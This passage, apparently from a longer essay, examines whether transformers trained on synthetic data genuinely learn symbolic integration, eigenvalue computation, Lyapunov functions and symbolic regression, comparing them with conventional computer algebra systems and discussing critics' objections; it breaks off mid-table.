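Most of Mathematica's failures were not due to the time limit. Its score was 77.8% after 5 seconds, 84.0% after 30 seconds and 84.6% after three minutes, when it was still working on 1.6% of the problems. Solving all of those would have raised its score only to 86.2%.

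Facebook AI's announcement, *Using neural networks to solve advanced mathematics equations* (2020), presented the result more favourably. It described the model as solving equations "using symbolic reasoning" and compared its 99.7% with Mathematica's 84%. The model's figure comes from 5,000 problems with 50 candidate answers each, and Mathematica's comes from 500 problems with one answer each. The announcement also reported that the model took less than half a second on most problems, while the other systems took several minutes. However, Mathematica solved more than three quarters of the integration problems within 5 seconds.

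One of the problems that Mathematica and Matlab missed is the earlier example with the expanded square,

(16x³ − 42x² + 2x) / √(−16x⁸ + 112x⁷ − 204x⁶ + 28x⁵ − x⁴ + 1),

which the model integrated at the first attempt. To solve it by hand, one can start with the numerator. Its integral is y = 4x⁴ − 14x³ + x², up to a constant. Squaring y gives

y² = 16x⁸ − 112x⁷ + 204x⁶ − 28x⁵ + x⁴,

so the expression under the root is exactly 1 − y². The function therefore has the form y′/√(1 − y²), and its integral is arcsin y. When Lample and Charton wrote the denominator as √(1 − (4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²)²), Mathematica found the answer too. It had the rule for the arcsine but did not recognise the expanded square.

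That is a weakness of particular programs rather than of rule-based software in general. Pasechnik (2019), in *Machine Learning people apparently built a symbolic integrator*, told developers of the free system Sage about the paper. In the discussion, Richard Fateman, who had earlier built a program that looks up integrals in tables, said that a search for this pattern would not be hard to write. The search would integrate the numerator, square the result and compare. Brent Baccala reported that the free system Axiom handles the integral well, whereas Sage needs a user who knows enough of Risch's theory to guide it. The video *The Facebook Integral* (Brent) shows both calculations.

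Fateman also offered an explanation of why backward problems are hard for conventional software. The derivative of a random expression is usually a sum, and many programs try to integrate a sum term by term. He took e^(−x³)/x⁴ as an example. Its derivative is

−3e^(−x³)/x² − 4e^(−x³)/x⁵.

Neither term has an elementary integral, although the sum does, so a program that separates the terms loses the information needed to find it. The free system Maxima returned an answer containing incomplete gamma functions, which are not elementary. Fateman checked the answer numerically, and it seemed to agree with the original expression.

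Lample and Charton's rules count an answer like Maxima's as a failure, because they group solutions that contain special functions or unevaluated integrals with cases in which the software found nothing. Some of Mathematica's failures may therefore be correct answers in a form the test did not accept. The paper doesn't report how many, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain under a more generous rule.

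### Davis's objections

Davis calls the model's performance impressive but considers the claim to have outperformed Mathematica "very much overstated". He corrects the claim to say that the model is better than Mathematica at integrating enormously complex functions of x whose integrals are much smaller elementary functions and contain no constants except the integers from −5 to 5. The last condition is slightly too strict, because simplification can combine the small integers that the generator draws into larger ones, such as the 14 in the answer to the arcsine problem. The rest of his correction describes the test accurately.

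He objects mainly to the choice of problems. The derivative of four nested sines is a product of four cosines, which contain three, two, one and no nested sines. The original has four functions and the derivative has ten; for n nested functions, the derivative has n(n + 1)/2. An integration test made of derivatives therefore consists largely of long problems with short answers, which the makers of Mathematica had little reason to care about. Roger Germundsson, who heads research and development at the company that makes Mathematica, told Quanta Magazine that the data were "a thin slice of possible expressions". He added that the comparison used only two of Mathematica's functions, one for integrals and one for differential equations, while users can combine them with hundreds of other tools.

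Qian Yun, who helps develop the free system FriCAS, tested this objection in November 2020 with the model that Lample and Charton had released. FriCAS contains an unusually complete version of Risch's algorithm. Another participant reported the results in the online discussion *Using neural networks to solve advanced mathematics equations*, which Luschny (2020) started. On the 9,986 forward test problems, FriCAS solved 9,980 in 71 seconds, or over 99.9%, while the model solved 95.6%. On the backward problems, FriCAS solved roughly 95%, compared with a published 99.5% for the model. The ranking therefore depends on the test set, as Davis suspected, but neither set is neutral, since the forward problems are ones that SymPy had already solved.

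Scores on backward problems also vary widely among conventional programs. SymPy solves 30%, Matlab 65.2%, Maple 67.4%, Mathematica 84.0% and FriCAS about 95%. On the products of simple functions that Kubota and colleagues generated, Mathematica solved 98.30% when given up to 12 hours per problem, only 12 problems fewer than the best single network. So a network's large lead over one program on one generator's problems is poor evidence that the network has found a better way to integrate.

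Fateman, writing as Richard F. (2019) on the Maxima mailing list, went further than Davis. He called the test set "rather artificial" and guessed that the model would score about 0% on the problem collections that developers use to compare their software. He did not run the test, and his guess seems much too low. The forward-trained model solves 93.6% of forward problems, which include functions as ordinary as arccos x. He later compared the model to a program that multiplies 10,000 large primes in pairs, stores the 10⁸ products with their factors, and then "factors" any number in its table faster than Mathematica. The comparison fails because the integration model solves nearly all the held-out problems, which are missing from its training set, while the factoring program can only handle products already in its table.

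Another objection, from Davis, is that the published test contains no problems that need to be simplified first. His example is sin²(e^(eˣ)) + cos²(e^(eˣ)), a complicated way of writing 1. François Charton told him that the system does not simplify a problem before passing it to the network and so could not have solved this one. Davis did not regard this as a serious flaw in the method, since one could run a simplifier first or extend the training data with an "uglifier" that rewrites simple expressions in complicated ways.

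Qian's experiments include a simple case of this kind. The model could integrate

(x + 1)² / ((x + 1)⁶ + 1),

whose integral is ⅓ arctan((x + 1)³). It failed when the same function was written in expanded form, with the denominator x⁶ + 6x⁵ + 15x⁴ + 20x³ + 15x² + 6x + 2. This is the reverse of the arcsine example, in which the model coped with an expanded square and Mathematica did not. Apparently the model recognises some expanded forms and misses others. A general procedure for integration would have to treat both versions of a function alike, or first bring them into the same form. One failure on a problem this short is more damaging to the idea of a general procedure than many failures on long ones would be, though it leaves open how often such failures occur.

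Davis also objects that the model always answers. The function 2x·e^(x²) has the integral e^(x²), but (2x + 1)·e^(x²) has no elementary integral. Given the second function, the network will still produce an answer, which will be wrong. Most long random functions also have no elementary integral. If a wrong answer is worse than none, Davis argues, Mathematica would easily beat the network on a test made of such functions, since it would return no answer or run out of time. The checker largely resolves this objection for the complete system, which can reject all the candidates and return nothing. Davis replies that the checker then has to decide whether two very complicated expressions are equal, which again requires good simplification software. The objection still applies to the network alone, because its training data contain no unsolvable problems and nothing in its output distinguishes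 a correct answer from an answer to a problem that has no solution.

Special functions raise a related problem. Mathematica can integrate log(1 − x)/x using a function called the polylogarithm, and can solve x²y″ + xy′ + (x² − 16)y = 0 with Bessel functions. The model's training data includes neither. Davis considers the comparison unfair, especially for differential equations, because Mathematica was searching a much larger space of possible solutions, while every test problem had a solution in the model's smaller space. According to Quanta Magazine, the Facebook group said that very simple modifications would let the model handle such functions. Davis agrees that one could add them to the generator. He expects little loss of accuracy for integration but a larger loss for differential equations, since many of the relevant functions take two arguments and so multiply the number of possible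 expressions.

The restriction to one variable is just as important in practice. The generator never produces a letter other than x in an integration problem, so Davis thinks it "essentially certain" that the model cannot integrate 1/(x² + a²). He says it falls far short of a high-school calculus student on such problems. This limit comes from the training data, so it doesn't show whether a network could learn to handle other letters. But the model's success with numbers is not evidence that it could do the same calculation with a symbol in their place.

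The model may also be unable to integrate some elementary functions of x alone. In 2019, Qian doubted that it could integrate x/√(x⁴ + 10x² − 96x − 71), whose integral is one eighth of a logarithm of an expression with terms up to x⁸ and a constant of 10,001. In the 2020 experiments, the model failed on a list of functions that contain roots and that FriCAS can integrate but other systems can't. Problems like these are rare under any of the generators, so failing on them barely lowers the model's held-out score.

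Davis suspected that the network relies on the order of factors. One could test this by shuffling the factors in the test problems, such as the four cosines above, and measuring the accuracy again, but neither Davis nor Lample and Charton report doing so. Davis also noticed that the data never include the sum of a typical forward problem and a typical backward problem. Welleck and colleagues later tested the model on sums of problems that it could solve separately.

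Finally, Davis stresses how much the model depends on conventional software. SymPy solved the forward problems, simplified the data and checked the answers, and any remedy for the gaps in simplification would add to this dependence. Lample and Charton acknowledge that the model's proposals are sometimes wrong and that an external program, not the model, establishes whether an answer is valid. They suggest adding neural components to existing mathematical software. Germundsson similarly expected neural networks to become "one of many tools". Dependence on SymPy is a good reason not to regard the model as a replacement for such software, but it doesn't show how the network finds its answers, since a network could learn a valid rule from examples that SymPy produced.

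Most of Davis's points likewise show, convincingly, that the test covers a narrow range of problems. He also describes the model as the "worst possible student", who has learned no rules. That is a claim about what happens within that range, and he offers little evidence for it. He mentions that the model occasionally writes an expression that is not well formed, but Lample and Charton report that this almost never happens, although nothing in the decoding procedure prevents it. A student who knew no rules and had only a feeling for what integrals look like would have trouble choosing exactly the right constants in 98.4% of cases. But partial rules or regularities of the generator could produce that score without any general understanding of integration.

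### Equivalent answers and problems that SymPy cannot solve

Two of Lample and Charton's observations are harder to reconcile with mere imitation of the training answers. One concerns the different ways in which the model writes a solution. For the equation

162x log x · y′ + 2y³ log² x − 81y log x + 81y = 0,

the ten best candidates from the beam were all correct, and no two were written alike. Among them were

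- 9√x · √(1/log x) / √(c + 2x)
- 9√x / √(c log x + 2x log x)
- 9 / √(c log x / x + 2 log x)

These three are equal for positive values of log x and of c + 2x. Others differ by a change of constant, such as replacing c with 2c. The network gave the best candidate an average probability of about 95% per symbol and the tenth about 79%, so even the tenth was far from random. Lample and Charton call it "very intriguing" that the model can find equivalent expressions without being trained to.

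The training data may have taught the network that several forms of an answer are acceptable, even though no training example was a rewriting task and the training objective gives credit only for the reference form. The generator can start from x log(c/x) or from x(c − log x), and both lead to the equation xy′ − y + x = 0, so the same problem can occur with differently written answers. Moreover, most of the ten candidates differ by local changes, such as moving a factor into or out of a square root. A network could learn these changes as valid rewriting rules without having a method for solving the equation. Even so, ten correct candidates are more than one would expect from a network that had stored a single answer and varied its symbols at random.

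The network writes the same solution in ten ways here, but this doesn't show that it recognises equal expressions in general. In Qian's experiment, it treated two ways of writing the same problem differently. The training data give it many opportunities to learn to write equivalent solutions but few to learn to recognise equivalent problems, because a simplifier has already put most of the problems into a standard form.

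The other observation concerns the forward-trained model, which learned only from functions that SymPy could integrate. It nevertheless solved some that SymPy could not, among them

x²(tan² x + 1) + 2x tan x + 1,

with the integral x² tan x + x. This resembles Fateman's example. Neither x²(tan² x + 1) nor 2x tan x has an elementary integral, but together they are the derivative of x² tan x. The model must have treated them as a pair, or recognised the whole expression, where term-by-term integration would have failed. Another of the functions was

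1 + 2 cos(2x) / √(sin²(2x) + 1),

whose integral is x + arsinh(sin 2x).

So the network did not simply reproduce the successes and failures of the program that supplied its training data. Solving these problems is a stronger result than solving typical test problems, because the forward generator would have discarded these functions. Lample and Charton list only a few examples and don't say how many such problems the model solved. A participant in Pasechnik's discussion ran at least some of the listed functions through FriCAS and reported no problems, so existing algorithms can handle those functions even though SymPy can't. The model's successes are also consistent with its having learned partial rules. A network that has learned to spot the two terms of a product rule, u′v and uv′, can put uv in its answer whether or not SymPy can integrate the sum.

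## Training on one distribution and testing on another

A general procedure for integration would work on a function wherever it came from. Lample and Charton gave each of their models the held-out problems of all three generators. With a beam size of 50, the models solved these percentages:

| Training data | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
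| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

The forward-trained and backward-trained models achieve near-perfect accuracy on problems generated in the same way as their training data, but do badly on each other's problems. With greedy decoding, their accuracy on each other's problems is even lower, at 10.9% for the forward-trained model and 18.9% for the backward-trained one. Neither model can have learned a general procedure, so their high accuracy on familiar kinds of problems must depend on something narrower.

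### Why the models fail on the opposite generator

Lample and Charton's explanation is length. On this account, the backward-trained model fails on functions like x⁵ sin x because it has learned to expect an answer shorter than the problem. The problem has six symbols in prefix notation. Its integral,

−x⁵ cos x + 5x⁴ sin x + 20x³ cos x − 60x² sin x − 120x cos x + 120 sin x,

has about 50. A network that expects a short answer may well stop before it has written all six terms.

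The length of the answers can't be the whole explanation. By-parts answers are on average about half as long as forward answers, yet the forward-trained model solves 88.9% of by-parts problems. It also integrated

(x tan x + log(x cos x) − 1) / log²(x cos x),

whose integral, x/log(x cos x), is only about a third as long as the problem. The length of the problem may matter more. Forward and by-parts problems are both short, whereas many backward problems are longer than the longest forward problem. The network receives each symbol together with its position in the string, so these problems contain positions that never occurred in forward training. Comparing problems of equal length from different generators would separate these effects, but Lample and Charton report no such comparison.

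Lample and Charton conclude that the apparent failure to generalize is "in fact a consequence of data generation", and that more varied data fixes it. Critics such as Barket and colleagues suspect that a mixture only teaches the network several patterns, so that each new kind of problem would have to be included in training. The last row of the table is consistent with both views, because a model trained on all three generators is no longer tested on an unfamiliar one. Better evidence comes from forward problems, where accuracy rose from 27.5% to 56.1% after Lample and Charton added by-parts data. This is a real gain on an unfamiliar generator, but the model still failed on about 2,200 of the 5,000 problems. Adding forward data reduced the failures to fewer than 300, so most of the improvement came from data of the same kind as the test.

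SymPy also can't integrate the function with log(x cos x), so the critics' reading doesn't predict the forward-trained model's success on it. But the model does much worse than SymPy on backward problems overall. SymPy solves about 1,500 of the 5,000 and the model about 860, so the model must miss at least 640 that SymPy can solve.

Another possible remedy is to change how the network receives an expression. Fan, Prugel-Bennett and Middleton (2026), in *Enhancing Transformer Representations of Symbolic ODE Expressions*, tried this with 500,000 of Lample and Charton's forward problems. They gave each symbol an address in the expression tree instead of numbering the symbols from left to right. The root has the address 0, and each step down appends a 0 for the left branch or a 1 for the right. They also added copies of the problems with the two sides of a + or × swapped, such as 2x + 1 for 1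 + 2x.

The addresses raised accuracy on held-out problems from 59.4 to 60.4%, and the addresses and copies together raised it to 62.4%. On Lample and Charton's own test files, the combination raised accuracy from 64.5 to 67.0% for forward problems and from 62.6 to 64.6% for by-parts problems. Every model scored higher on these files than on the held-out problems, so they are not a harder test, although Fan and colleagues call them out-of-distribution because their expressions have different lengths from those in the training set. The study includes no backward problems. It also doesn't test the models on problems with swapped factors, which would have measured the dependence on order that Davis suspected.

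### Choosing which matrices to train on

The three integration generators differ in many ways. Matrices allow cleaner experiments because researchers can change one property at a time. A matrix is a table of numbers that turns one list of numbers, or vector, into another. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. These two vectors are eigenvectors, which the matrix stretches without turning. The stretching factors, 3 and 1, are its eigenvalues. A symmetric matrix with n rows has n eigenvalues. For larger matrices, software usually finds them by repeated approximation.

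In *Linear algebra with transformers*, Charton (2021) trained transformers to compute eigenvalues from examples alone. The network takes the 25 entries of a symmetric 5×5 matrix, rounded to three significant digits, and outputs the five eigenvalues in descending order. In the tests on other distributions, an answer counts as correct if its absolute errors add up to less than 2% of the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values.

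A random matrix can be made by drawing each entry independently. As the matrix grows, its eigenvalues λ approach a semicircle distribution, with density √(4σ² − λ²)/(2πσ²) between −2σ and 2σ. A model trained on such matrices solved practically all new ones made the same way. Charton then changed the spread of the entries in the test matrices. Accuracy stayed around 96% for spreads between 0.6 and 1 times the training value, but fell to 26% at 1.1 times and to 2% at 1.3 times. Multiplying a matrix by 1.3 multiplies its eigenvalues by 1.3, so a general procedure would have passed this test easily.

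To change the eigenvalues alone, one can split a random matrix into its eigenvalues and eigenvectors, replace the eigenvalues with draws from another distribution, and reassemble it. Charton (2022), in *What is my math transformer doing?*, compared seven distributions. The semicircle, uniform, Gaussian and Laplace distributions are symmetric around zero, and the Laplace distribution produces more very large values than the Gaussian. The other three produce only positive eigenvalues. Two take the absolute values of semicircle and Laplace draws, and the third, the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, arises when one multiplies a random matrix by its own mirror image. Each column below stands for one model, named after its training distribution, and gives its accuracy in percent on 5×5 matrices from each test distribution:

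| Test data | Semicircle model | Uniform model | Gaussian model | Laplace model | Absolute semicircle model | Absolute Laplace model | Marchenko–Pastur model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semicircle | 100 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | 34 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Gaussian | 36 | 76 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Laplace | 39 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Absolute semicircle | 1 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
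| Absolute Laplace | 5 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 78 | 100 | 76 |
| Marchenko–Pastur | 0 | 2 | 99 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 100 |

All seven models score 100% on held-out matrices from their own training distribution, so that test can't be used to rank them. On the other test sets, the semicircle model scores between 0 and 39%, while the Laplace model scores 100% on every one. The semicircle model may do worse because it depends on a regularity that the other test sets lack. The eigenvalues of matrices with independent entries tend to be evenly spaced, and a network can partly guess them from the typical size of the entries, as Charton noted in 2021.

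The Laplace model shows that training doesn't have to include every distribution a model will be tested on. But variety in the training data isn't enough to produce this result. In the 2021 experiments, Charton trained one model on matrices with independent entries of many different sizes. It handled rescaled matrices, but solved only 53 to 68% of the uniform, Gaussian and Laplace problems and none of the positive ones. Another model, trained on a mixture of semicircle and positive matrices, learned the positive ones but solved at most 45% of the problems from the other distributions. A model trained on a mixture of semicircle and Laplace matrices solved at least 96% of the problems from every distribution tested.

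Models reached high accuracy on semicircle matrices with fewer training examples when they were trained on Laplace or Gaussian matrices than when they were trained on semicircle matrices. Reaching 99% took 3.6 million semicircle examples, but only 2.7 million Laplace or 2.4 million Gaussian examples. For 8×8 matrices, the Gaussian model reached 99% on the semicircle test after 11.4 million examples and the Laplace model after 13.2 million, while the best semicircle model was at 0.5% after 36 million. If the networks worked by retrieving near-copies of training examples, the model trained on semicircle matrices should have had the advantage.

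### Rare cases and absent cases

Charton argues that these results rule out the idea that transformers "merely interpolate" between memorized examples. The argument rests on the test sets in which all eigenvalues are positive. An 8×8 matrix with Laplace or Gaussian eigenvalues has only a 0.4% chance of meeting that condition, so the training and test data hardly overlap. Yet both models score at least 99% on the absolute semicircle and absolute Laplace tests.

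Each eigenvalue is positive with probability ½, so all eight are positive with probability (½)⁸, or about 0.4%. The models trained on 36 million examples, so their training data included about 140,000 matrices with only positive eigenvalues. These were a small share of the data, but there could be enough of them to learn from.

Other figures from the same experiments are better evidence that the models do not rely on stored examples. An 8×8 symmetric matrix has 36 independent entries, which allow 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) patterns of plus and minus signs, so a test matrix will rarely share even its sign pattern with any of the 36 million training matrices. For 5×5 matrices, the Gaussian model also needed fewer examples. It reached 99% on the absolute semicircle test after 2.1 million, of which about 66,000 had only positive eigenvalues, while models trained only on matrices with positive eigenvalues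 needed between 3.9 and 7.5 million. The Gaussian model must therefore have learned most of what it needed from matrices with eigenvalues of both signs.

This doesn't rule out interpolation in a looser sense. Eigenvalues change smoothly as the entries of a matrix change. Most individual eigenvalues in the absolute Laplace test have sizes that are common in Laplace training data, and only the combination of signs is rare. A network that approximates a smooth function well over the region covered by Laplace matrices will also do well in the part of it where all the eigenvalues are positive.

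The models trained on positive matrices had no negative eigenvalues in their training data. They score between 0 and 5% on the four symmetric distributions, which Charton attributes to the few test matrices that happen to be positive. Their training answers never contain a minus sign, so training pushes the probability of writing one towards zero. The mathematical gap between the two cases is small, because adding a number c to every diagonal entry raises every eigenvalue by c. Someone who could solve only the positive case could add a large enough c to make a matrix positive, find its eigenvalues and subtract c from each. Training on positive matrices did not reward the models for learning this method.

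The Laplace model's accuracy on Marchenko–Pastur matrices also falls as the matrices grow, from 100% for 5×5 to 97% for 8×8 and 74% for 10×10. The Gaussian model's accuracy falls further, from 99% to 41% and then 3%. Large eigenvalues may be responsible, though Charton doesn't test this explanation. In Charton's construction, the average Marchenko–Pastur eigenvalue doubles from about 29 to 58 between 5×5 and 10×10, while the spread of semicircle eigenvalues grows only from about 13 to 18. If the Gaussian and Laplace eigenvalues have a spread similar to the semicircle's, the largest test eigenvalues become very rare in the Laplace training data and practically absent from the Gaussian data.

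In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) tested cases that were rare in training separately from cases that were absent. They listed about 7 million short programs that compute a function of one variable, using up to six operations such as +, × and sin. Transformers received 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and had to write a program that produced those outputs from the inputs. For the test of rare cases, the researchers changed only how often each kind of program appeared. A model trained on a diverse sample got about 19% right at the first attempt on all three test distributions. A model trained to cover as many shapes of graph as possible scored 30.5% on its own training distribution and about 10% on the others.

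To test absent cases, they trained on the 80% of programs nearest the centre of the collection and tested on the outer 20%. When they measured distance by the shape of the graph, accuracy was 13.1% both inside and outside the central 80%. When they measured it by the structure of the program, accuracy fell from 18.8% inside to 13.0% outside. The models did no worse on unfamiliar graphs, but lost almost a third of their accuracy when the answer needed an unfamiliar structure. This resembles the failure of the positive-only eigenvalue models, whose correct answers would have needed a symbol missing from all the training answers. The comparison is loose, because the program models had low accuracy even on programs similar to their training data.

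Voigt and colleagues also found that the out-of-distribution problems the models solved were, on average, closer to a training example than the ones they failed. They call this "fuzzy behavioral retrieval". But a network that had learned partial rules would also do better near its training examples, because its rules are more likely to apply there.

### What wrong answers get right

Errors can help distinguish stored answers from learned rules. In the diagonalization task, the network has to give both eigenvalues and eigenvectors. A symmetric matrix always has a full set of eigenvectors that have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. In the 2022 experiments, Charton tested a model on 50,000 5×5 matrices, and it was accurate in 92.0% of cases. The eigenvalues, however, were within 1% of the true values in 99.9% of cases, so they were right in nearly all of the 4,000 failures. The rows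 and columns of the predicted eigenvector matrix also had lengths within 1% of 1 in 98.9% of cases.

The same holds for much weaker models. On 6×6 matrices, a model solved only 43% of the problems, but its eigenvalues were within 1% of the true values in 99.6% of cases, and its eigenvectors had the right lengths in 93.1%. Almost all the failures came from eigenvectors that were not quite perpendicular. In 90% of the 5×5 failures, at least one angle between them was off by more than 0.03 radians, or 1.7 degrees.

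Unit-length eigenvectors are weak evidence of understanding, because every answer in the training data has them and a network could learn unit length as part of the output format. The eigenvalues are different for every matrix, so a network that adapted stored answers should get them wrong about as often as the eigenvectors. Correct eigenvalues with slightly skewed eigenvectors look more like the result of a partial method that computes the eigenvalues reliably but the eigenvectors only roughly.

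The skew also makes the failures predictable. The condition number of a matrix is the ratio between the most and the least that it stretches any vector, and it is exactly 1 for a matrix of perpendicular unit vectors. Charton's rule of trusting a predicted eigenvector matrix if its condition number is below 1.045 correctly separates successes from failures in 99.3% of cases.

For matrix inversion, one can predict failure from the problem alone. The inverse of M is the matrix M⁻¹ for which M⁻¹M is the identity matrix I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A model's prediction P counts as correct if PM is within 5% of I. By this measure, the model solved 89.0% of the problems, yet P was within 5% of the true inverse in 98.2%. The two measures differ because

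PM − I = (P − M⁻¹)M,

so multiplying by M can magnify a small error in P. Take M with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), whose inverse has rows (101, −100) and (−100, 100). If a network writes 102 instead of 101, an error of 1% in one entry, the first row of PM becomes (2, 1) instead of (1, 0).

The magnification is at most roughly the condition number of M, so with an error of 0.1% in P, the product should stay within 5% up to a condition number of about 50. Charton found that predicting success below a condition number of 62 and failure above it was right in 98.0% of cases. The average condition number was 15.8 for successes and 640.5 for failures. These errors are poor evidence against a general procedure, since any method that rounds to three digits would have trouble with the same matrices.

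A larger supply of extreme cases is not the general explanation for why Laplace training works so well. Charton tested this idea on matrix inversion, where the extreme cases are matrices with large condition numbers. The uniform distribution has the fewest of these, yet models trained on uniform eigenvalues transferred to other distributions about as well as models trained on Laplace eigenvalues. There is still no way to tell in advance which training distribution will transfer well.

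### Lyapunov functions

Matrix software already computes eigenvalues faster and more accurately than a transformer. For Lyapunov functions, no general method exists. They concern dynamical systems, which are rules for how quantities change over time, such as x′ = −x + y and y′ = −x − y. A system is stable if a state that starts close to the resting point (0, 0) stays close to it. In 1892, the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed that one can prove stability by finding a function V that behaves like height in a bowl. V must be zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, grow without limit far away, and never increase as the system moves. For this example V = x² + y² works, because its rate of change is

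2x(−x + y) + 2y(−x − y) = −2x² − 2y²,

which is never positive.

Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, trained transformers to find V from the system. Their backward generator draws V first, then builds a system that moves partly downhill and partly sideways, in directions that leave V unchanged. In the example, the downhill part is (−x, −y) and the sideways part is (y, −x). If the generator used only the downhill part, the network could recover V by integration. If it scaled the sideways directions to length 1, the formulas would contain a factor that reveals V. The generator avoids both shortcuts and simplifies the system to hide how it was built. A forward generator instead draws random polynomial systems and keeps those that existing software can solve, which limits it to two or three equations.

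A model trained on a million backward polynomial systems solved 99% of held-out ones at the first attempt. With 50 attempts, it solved 73% of forward systems, and a model trained on backward systems that also contain functions such as cos x and eˣ solved 75%. Alfarano and colleagues infer that the models did not simply learn to reverse the generator, because then the models would have scored close to zero on forward systems. These scores are much higher than the backward-trained integration model's 27.5%, but the task is also more forgiving. For x′ = −x and y′ = −y, every function ax² + by² with positive a and b is a valid answer. Fifty simple sums of squares might solve many small systems, so it is hard to judge the 73% without testing such a list.

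Forward-trained models solved only 10 to 15% of backward systems. Alfarano and colleagues suggest that the models' training sets, of 100,000 and 300,000 systems, were too small. Accuracy was probably also low because half of the backward systems have four or five equations, and the forward data contain no systems of that size.

The backward-trained models also did badly on barrier functions, which have to satisfy a weaker condition. A barrier function may be zero away from the resting point, as x² is wherever x = 0. The polynomial model solved only 35% of these problems. The researchers then added small numbers of forward examples to the million backward ones and tested again:

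| Forward examples added | Lyapunov test (%) | Barrier test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 35 |
| 30 barrier | 75 | 61 |
| 300 barrier | 83 | 89 |
| 3,000 barrier | 85 | 93 |
| 100 Lyapunov | 82 | 29 |
| 1,000 Lyapunov | 83 | 37 |
| 10,000 Lyapunov | 86 | 38 |

Thirty examples in a million probably prompted the network to produce a new form of answer using what it had already learned, since so few could hardly teach it a new method. The kind of example matters more than the number, since 30 barrier examples raised the barrier score by 26 points and 10,000 Lyapunov examples raised it by only 3. Both readings of the integration results are partly right here, because someone has to supply the missing kind of problem, but very few examples are enough.

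The most direct test used new random systems, excluding those that a simple calculation shows to be unstable. A model trained on the backward data plus 300 barrier examples found Lyapunov functions for 10.1% of 60,412 polynomial systems with two to five equations. A conventional solver found them for 0.7%, and the best of three other neural methods for 2.1%. No known algorithm covers systems that also contain non-polynomial functions, but a similar model found Lyapunov functions for 12.7% of 19,746 such systems. Many of the remaining systems may be unstable and have no Lyapunov function, so an unsolved system is not necessarily a failure. Separate software checked the answers, so they are useful regardless of how the network found them.

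As with SymPy, a model could do better than the kind of program that solved its training problems. On systems of two or three equations, a model trained only on forward barrier problems solved 11.7%, and the conventional solver 1.1%. A model's discoveries can also be added to its training data, as Lample and Charton had suggested for integration. When Alfarano and colleagues added 1,000 checked discoveries, the model's success rate on new systems of this size rose from 11.7 to 13.5%. Adding 5,000 gave the same rate, but the score on the forward Lyapunov test fell from 84 to 72%.

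The researchers also gave each of 25 first-year master's students three systems to solve in 30 minutes. The students solved 9.33% of them, while the model solved 84% of the set the problems came from. Alfarano and colleagues suggest that the transformer may have "a kind of 'super-intuition'" rather than claiming that it reasons.

### Recovering formulas from numbers

Symbolic regression is the task of finding the formula behind a set of data points. In *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression*, Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues (2025) tested four transformers that earlier researchers had trained on synthetic formulas from Lample and Charton's expression generator. They also tested TPSR, which combines one of these transformers with a search, and PySR, which searches for a formula without previous training. They gave each method 255 data points for each of 144 known formulas,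 mostly from physics.

The formulas stayed the same throughout, and only the range of the input numbers changed. The points came from the same range as in the transformer's training, from a smaller box inside that range, or from a box outside it. For NeSymReS, the most successful of the four transformers, the training range was −10 to 10. A method recovered a formula if its answer matched the true one up to an added or multiplied constant. The recovery rates in percent were:

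| Method | Training range | Smaller box inside it | Outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeSymReS | 31 | 24 | 4 |
| SymFormer | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| TF4SR | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E2E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TPSR (E2E with search) | 35 | 32 | 6 |
| PySR (search only) | 45 | 44 | 40 |

Some of the scores inside the training range are low because SymFormer was trained on formulas with at most two variables and NeSymReS on formulas with at most three. But scores still drop outside the range when only two-variable formulas are counted, with NeSymReS falling from 64% to 18% and SymFormer from 52% to 0%. Across all formulas outside the range, fitting an ordinary polynomial recovers 13%, more than any of the transformers.

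E2E recovered none of the formulas, yet its predictions fit the data better than those of the other three transformers. For the force on a charge, F = qE, it returned 1.02qE + 0.014q − 0.039E when the points came from outside its training range. Voigt and colleagues took an expression E2E had produced for one two-variable formula and adjusted its 12 constants to fit other two-variable formulas from physics. The average R² was 0.989, where 1 is a perfect fit. A cubic polynomial with ten constants did slightly better, at 0.996. E2E's expression was flexible enough to fit many different formulas, so its good fit was not evidence that it had found the right one.

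Voigt and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns instead of learning building blocks that they can recombine. They also conclude, from further experiments with a model they trained themselves, that larger or more diverse training sets are unlikely to solve the problem. The experiment with ranges can't establish this second point, because the training data included nothing from the outside ranges. In Charton's 2021 experiments, training on matrices with entries of many sizes fixed a similar failure, raising accuracy on rescaled matrices from 7–12% to at least 97%. Failures on exact formulas may be harder to fix this way, because an eigenvalue can be slightly off and still count as correct, while an extra term of 0.014q makes the formula wrong.

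## Small changes, sums and larger problems

A model can fail on a new distribution for several reasons at once, because the new problems may differ from the old ones in length, form and the size of their numbers. Welleck and colleagues made smaller changes that are easier to interpret. They altered a constant, multiplied a solved problem by a number, or added solved problems together. None of these changes requires a new technique. The integral of 53x⁴² follows from the same rule as the integral of 26x⁴², and the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals.

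Welleck and colleagues tested the model Lample and Charton had released, which was trained on all three kinds of data. With ten candidates per problem, it solves more than 95% of the held-out problems from each generator. They measured failures by Fail@k, the share of problems for which none of the k candidates is correct. For example, if the first correct candidate comes 1st, 3rd and 12th for three of four problems, and the fourth has no correct candidate, then Fail@1 is 75%, Fail@10 is 50% and Fail@50 is 25%. In nearly all the tests, they counted a problem as solved if SymPy timed out while checking the candidates, which can only lower the failure rates. They left out hyperbolic functions because SymPy often can't simplify them.

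### Changed constants

The simplest tests used basic functions with random constants up to 100. In other tests, Welleck and colleagues took validation problems f that the model could solve, and multiplied them by k or 1/k or added a simple term. These are the failure rates in percent:

| Problem | Fail@1 | Fail@10 | Fail@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁x | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
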